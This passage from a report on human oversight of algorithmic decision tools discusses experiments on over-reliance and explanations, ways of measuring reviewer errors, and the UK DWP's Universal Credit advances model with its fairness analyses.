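The cases suggest that reviewers need time, as well as information that does not come from the tool. The Allegheny screeners, for example, had information from callers and original records. Reviewers also need the authority to disagree without being punished, and feedback on how their decisions turned out, which Dutch probation officers seldom received. These conditions make useful review possible but do not guarantee it. Many American judges make poor overrides even though they have ample authority and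 the case file, perhaps partly because they lack feedback on needless detentions. The AI Act covers authority and training, but Articles 14 and 26 do not specifically require independent information or feedback.

### An experiment on discriminatory advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers would stop a discriminatory system. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models used neither gender nor nationality. The "generic" models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

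In 2023, the researchers then had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some participants had no advice, some had advice from a fair model, and others had advice from a generic one. In the instructions, the researchers told them which model, if any, was advising them and warned that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

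| Advice | Participants | Gender favoured in choices | Nationality favoured in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Women | Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | Neither | Germans |
| Generic model | 477 | Men | Germans |

Participants followed the two kinds of model at the same low rate. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Still, the models' weak influence turned a preference for women into a preference for men.

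They also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more often when its recommendations matched those preferences, which sounds like selective adherence. But participants' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so the advice does not seem to have increased the effect of personal prejudice.

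The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. However, it paid participants for choosing productive applicants, not for treating applicants equally, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' own checks. A participant who followed a generic model could therefore predict productivity well and still make an unlawful decision. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Public officials have different duties, and an agency that explicitly made them responsible for preventing discrimination might get better results.

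### Explanations, warnings and judging first

The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not make people follow the discriminatory model less than the fair one. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. But the content of a warning may matter, since training that explained the errors helped Skitka's students more than a prompt to verify did. None of this evidence suggests that warnings increased over-reliance.

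Explanations sometimes made people less likely to catch a system's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

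Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people worked on mazes with solutions suggested by an AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much less work than solving the maze. For OxRec, this suggests that showing officers all thirteen weights might help little, while a note that the tool does not account for psychosis would show them exactly when to depart from it.

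Requiring officials to record a judgement before they see the machine's advice is a more promising remedy for over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this measure, a forced wait, and advice shown only on request with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the three measures reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants liked them less. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had people judge imaginary defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement.

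Judging first can also introduce errors, because people may defend an answer they have already given. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI system's advice were less likely to agree with it, even when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Asking officials to judge first therefore makes most sense where the main problem is that they follow bad advice, and could do harm where they already reject too much good advice.

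Requiring officers to record a judgement before they saw the OxRec score might have reduced the anchoring that worried the Inspectorate. It would have added some work, but it would also have shown how often officers changed their minds after seeing the score.

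## Ways of finding the errors, compared across the cases

The easiest figure to take from an agency's records is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which officials decide as the tool recommends. It was 78% for OxRec and 70% for the PSA in Dane County. An agency cannot tell from this rate whether officials use advice well, because it includes agreement with both right and wrong advice.

### Why agreement rates mislead

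Suppose officials decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases with a tool that gives the right advice in 900 of them. An auditor later works out the right answer in every case:

| | Officials followed the advice | Officials overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Advice wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Officials agreed with the machine in 93.5% of cases. They made 125 errors by following 80 wrong recommendations and overriding 45 right ones. The machine alone would have made 100 errors.

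Two other rates from the same table measure how officials treat the advice:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations = 80/100 = 80%

under-reliance rate = right recommendations overridden / all right recommendations = 45/900 = 5%

The 5% still accounts for more than a third of the errors, because right advice is much more common than wrong advice. The over-reliance rate for wrong flags is the rate of commission errors, and the over-reliance rate for wrongly unflagged cases is the rate of omission errors.

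Officials can agree with a system at the same rate and make very different numbers of errors. They would have agreed with 93.5% of the recommendations if they had followed all 900 right ones and 35 of the 100 wrong ones, which would have produced 35 errors. The agreement rate would have been the same if they had followed 835 right ones and all 100 wrong ones, but they would have made 165 errors.

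Some officials who follow wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it, so measuring the tool's effect also requires a group that decides the same cases unaided. If that group got 30 of the 100 cases with wrong advice wrong, and 135 of the 900 with correct advice, the advice added 50 errors and prevented 90. Officials would make fewer errors with the tool than without it, although the tool alone would make fewer still.

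### How the errors came to light

All these rates require someone to know the right answers, and agencies seldom do. In most of the cases, someone had to look outside the agency's ordinary records to find the error:

| Case | Source of error | Time undetected | What exposed it | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Database queries that returned zero | Up to 17 months | Recalculation of past scores | The county later replaced the model, data sources and policies |
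| Robodebt | Income averaging | None, since lawyers warned of it in 2014, but it continued until 2019 | Legal advice, tribunal rulings and lawsuits | Cancelled unlawful debts, including some for real overpayments |
| MiDAS | Mismatched records treated as fraud | About 22 months of automatic decisions | Review of past cases | Staff took over the decisions, according to the agency |
| OxRec | Swapped formulas and other software faults | Seven years | Inspection of the code and a test of every input | Repairing the swap may have given some short-term prisoners the wrong formula |
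| HMRC | Incomplete travel data and a delayed payroll check | About two months | Claimants' calls, then an audit | Fewer wrongful suspensions, possibly more missed ineligible claims |
| Amsterdam | Bias in a model trained on past investigations | Found before live use | Test on past applications | Bias nearly vanished on old applications but reversed in the live pilot |
| Police face matching | A threshold with unequal error rates | Partly known in 2022, measured in 2024 | Laboratory tests | Less bias but fewer leads, so police reversed it |
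| West Midlands Police | A football match invented by Copilot | Weeks | Scrutiny by MPs | The force suspended Copilot |

How quickly people found an error seems to have depended largely on who could see it. HMRC's claimants lost money immediately and phoned, whereas a Dutch defendant had no way of knowing that a percentage was wrong by five points.

### Recalculating scores and comparing stages

The Inspectorate tested OxRec by running every possible combination of inputs through two versions of the calculation. This method can catch software faults that affect only rare combinations, but it requires access to the code, a published formula and a manageable number of inputs. It would not work for photographs, where testers have to use a sample.

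Testing all possible inputs cannot find bad data or a fault in the rule itself, such as Robodebt's income averaging. Recalculating real people's scores from the original records, as researchers did in Allegheny County, can reveal wrong inputs. Unlike the first method, it also shows how many people an error affected.

Comparing a pilot with its rollout stage by stage, as the auditors of HMRC's travel data did, is better for finding changes in the work around a tool. It cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time, or reveal a flaw present in both the pilot and the rollout, such as treating people who did not reply as ineligible.

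### Checking a random sample beside the flagged cases

An agency can find out what its tool missed by checking a random sample of unflagged cases the same way it checks flagged ones.

The sample often has to be large. If a benefit office's tool leaves 94,100 claims unflagged and 1,000 of them contain errors, a random check of 1,000 unflagged claims would find about 11 errors, but chance could easily make it 4 or 17. The office's estimate of the errors it missed could therefore range from about 400 to 1,600.

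A random sample also gives a baseline for judging the flags. If 20% of flagged claims contain errors, the tool is useful when the rate among all claims is 5%, but not when it is also 20%. For a fair comparison, the staff checking the claims should not know which ones the tool flagged, and should count the same things as errors in both groups.

### Measuring how officials respond

Faults such as Allegheny County's let researchers study how officials respond to wrong advice in real work. This is possible only if the agency kept both the score it displayed and the data needed to calculate the correct one. Researchers also cannot choose the errors, which in Allegheny were mostly missing flags.

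Researchers can measure the overall effect of having a tool by showing its scores to a random subset of officials, or for a random subset of cases. The trials in Colorado and Dane County did this, and the method partly gets around the selective-labels problem. But if a tool helps in some cases and misleads in others, the effects could cancel out and the trial could find no overall effect. To tell the helpful cases from the misleading ones, researchers would have to find out afterwards which scores were wrong.

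Planting known errors measures over-reliance most directly. Airport X-ray systems can insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. An agency could likewise put invented files with wrong scores into caseworkers' queues and count how often caseworkers followed those scores. If they followed the wrong score in 80% of 200 planted files, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points.

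None of the agencies in these cases is known to have planted files containing errors to test its reviewers. The planted files would have to look real, and someone would have to remove them before they led to a letter or a home visit. In child protection, reviewing them would also take staff time away from real children. Frequent tests might make staff more alert than usual, and designers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Still, an agency that relies on human review as its main safeguard has few other ways to test it before a real error occurs.

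### Complaints, appeals and lawsuits

Complaints can expose a harm that nobody designed a test for. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, used to suspend Universal Credit claims that its software had flagged. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official told MPs the DWP had stopped doing so routinely after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives".

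People rarely complain about errors that benefit them or that they cannot see, so complaints are more useful for prompting checks of similar cases than for estimating an error rate. Appeals produce a reasoned decision about one person, but an agency may ignore that decision when it decides other people's cases, as Australia's government did with Robodebt. Lawsuits can force an agency to disclose documents, but they can take years.

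### A test for fixes

Before introducing a fix, an agency can run past cases through the old and new versions of its tool, list everyone whose result changes and check a sample of them. In an invented example, an office does this with 10,000 old claims. The old version flags 800 and the new one flags 760. The total falls by only 40, but 260 results change, because 150 claims lose their flag and 110 gain one.

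Staff check 50 claims from each list. Of the 50 that lost a flag, 40 were sound and 10 contained errors. Of the 50 that gained one, 20 contained errors and 30 were sound. Applying these shares to the full lists gives:

| | Claims | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag removed | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Flag added | 110 | 44 | 66 |
| Total | 260 | 164 | 96 |

The new version makes 68 fewer errors overall, but it gets 96 claims wrong that the old version got right. The office can look for what those 96 have in common and perhaps fix the new version before anyone is affected. With only 50 claims checked, the estimates are rough. The 30 new missed errors could easily be 17 or 50, so the office should check more claims if the mistakes would be serious.

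For OxRec, the list would have shown how repairing only the swapped formulas would affect people detained for less than six months. But the test cannot find errors that both versions make. It also would not have shown HMRC the effect of moving the payroll check, because the travel match itself had not changed. Past cases may also differ from new ones, as in Amsterdam. An agency can reduce that risk by running both versions on new cases for a while and acting only on the old version's results.

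### DWP's advances model

DWP uses several of these methods. Each year it checks random samples of claims for five or six benefits, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). In 2025–26, it estimated that overpayments made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending. The samples also reveal the department's own mistakes, including £1.2 billion in underpayments across all benefits. A tool built to find fraud would not look for these.

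The department's main machine-learning tool scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for new claimants waiting for their first payment. The model refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that after DWP allowed online applications, it suspected fraud in 100,000 claims worth £98–147 million over about 18 months.

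DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, describes a safeguard against automation bias. Employees do not see the score or learn that the model made the referral. DWP also sends them a random sample of low-risk requests, so they cannot assume that every referral is suspicious. This is much better than the Dutch probation service's practice of copying OxRec's result into the officer's report. However, employees who do not know that a model chose the case cannot allow for the model's known weaknesses.

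DWP says the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample (2.9 times), and describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests in equal numbers. If h is the fraud rate among high-risk requests and l the rate among low-risk ones, the rate in such a sample is (h + l)/2. This is at least half of h, so the model could do at most twice as well. The figure of 2.9 is possible only if DWP adjusted the sample to match the real mix of requests, and the assessment contains no mention of this step.

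Requests the model flags are three times as likely to be fraudulent as requests overall, but the overall rate is unknown, so we don't know how often the flags are right. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of the model's flags would be right. This is a rough guide, because the estimate measures money lost after checks, not the number of fraudulent requests. DWP could settle the question by publishing the shares of high-risk and low-risk requests that employees refused. The low-risk share would also help show how much fraud the model misses.

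The model's effect on fraud is also hard to measure. DWP's estimated range for losses on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, and DWP has no formal programme of random checks that would measure the losses precisely, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. DWP says its wider controls prevented much more. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, thinks the small saving raises doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

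### What the fairness analyses found

A DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that DWP had at first said only that the results gave no immediate concerns. The charity later obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

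In July 2025, DWP published detailed results for the first time. It compared how often the model referred each group and how often employees then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
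| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55–65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35–44, but its referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct. This is good evidence that it referred too many older people. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49, where 1 means no difference, but this group made up only 0.1% of the data.

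The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) concludes that the model referred too many of them. But their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, which could also happen if the model applied the same standard to both groups and fraud was more common in one. Even so, non-UK applicants were at least 2.27 times as likely as UK applicants to be referred and then approved, and so to undergo an unnecessary check.

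DWP treats a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. Couples pass this test, but a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant. If employees refused 20% of the single claimants the model referred, they would have refused about 5% of the couples. Referrals of people who reported an illness were also much less accurate. The test therefore seems to have missed two groups that the model may refer too often.

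None of these comparisons can detect bias among the employees, because DWP uses their decisions as the right answers. DWP adds that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a high ratio for a group does not mean that its real members commit more fraud. DWP could test only age among the characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about the others. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, argues that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

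DWP concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, partly because a person makes every decision. High-risk requests that an employee approved had a median delay of one day. This excludes people whom an employee wrongly refused, although they could appeal or apply again.

IMA (2026), the authority that monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, says DWP assured it, in unpublished information, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This does not rule out a difference in treatment, because other inputs can stand in for nationality, as Amsterdam found.

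### Retraining and openness

DWP promised in 2025 to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Its transparency record for the tool, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that DWP retrains the model if a fairness assessment finds disparities. By that standard, the 2024 analysis was already a reason to retrain it. Trendall expected an effectiveness assessment in 2026 to describe the changes, and DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July.

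The test for fixes would suit the retrained model, but DWP does not know the right answer for most past requests because it paid them automatically. Employees reviewed only the requests that the model or another control referred and those in the random sample. To use the test, DWP would need to review some new requests that only the retrained model flags, and keep reviewing a random sample of requests from people the model no longer flags.

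Outsiders cannot run the test because the transparency record withholds the model's architecture and most details of its data. DWP argues that fraudsters could use this information. That is a fair reason to keep the inputs secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold error rates.

MPs want departments to use more of these tools. In *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee called the use of analytics against fraud and error "underdeveloped", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). The committee put annual losses across government at £55–81 billion and criticised a lack of ambition. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, cited DWP's advances model as an example of why departments must be open about machine learning, Trendall reports.

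### Housing benefit flags and claim reviews

DWP also scores every housing benefit recipient to find awards that may be wrong, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. The department's random sampling, which estimated that 6.2% of housing benefit spending was overpaid in 2025–26, gives a partial baseline for judging these flags. The estimate is a share of money, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of flagged claims that turn out to be wrong. To make that comparison, DWP would need to count wrong awards in both the flagged group and the random sample.

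Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff recheck existing Universal Credit claims, has a similar problem. DWP selects the claims using automation and data matching, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. In 2024–25, the reviews found that 20% of claims were incorrect, while DWP's random sample found 24%, so on these figures alone, choosing claims at random would have found more incorrect claims per review.

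DWP told the National Audit Office that the two exercises were not directly comparable. The random sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews aim to find larger ones, which could explain the gap. If a third of the errors in the random sample were too small for the reviews to pursue, excluding them would reduce its rate to 16%, and the targeting would have helped. DWP could check this by applying the same minimum error size to both.

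In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The minister Lilian Greenwood answered that DWP did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (*Social Security Benefits*, Spencer and Greenwood, 2026). That may be accurate, because the department's best-known model, which covers advances, refers requests to an employee for review before payment, but she gave no figures for that model or any other.

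The following month, DWP disclosed it was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said existing safeguards would apply and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Staff will still decide each case. DWP says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion. It also says some of the model's criteria must stay secret.

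The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. It also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most people reviewed go through an intrusive check that finds nothing wrong. A new model could reduce or increase that burden, depending on its accuracy.

The live test could show which is happening if DWP randomly splits its reviews among claims chosen by the model, by the current method and by lottery. Reviewers would not know which method had selected a claim. DWP could then compare how many errors each method found, how much money was involved and how many people in each group of claimants faced a needless review. The claims chosen by lottery would also reveal underpayments and other errors that neither the model nor the current method looks for.
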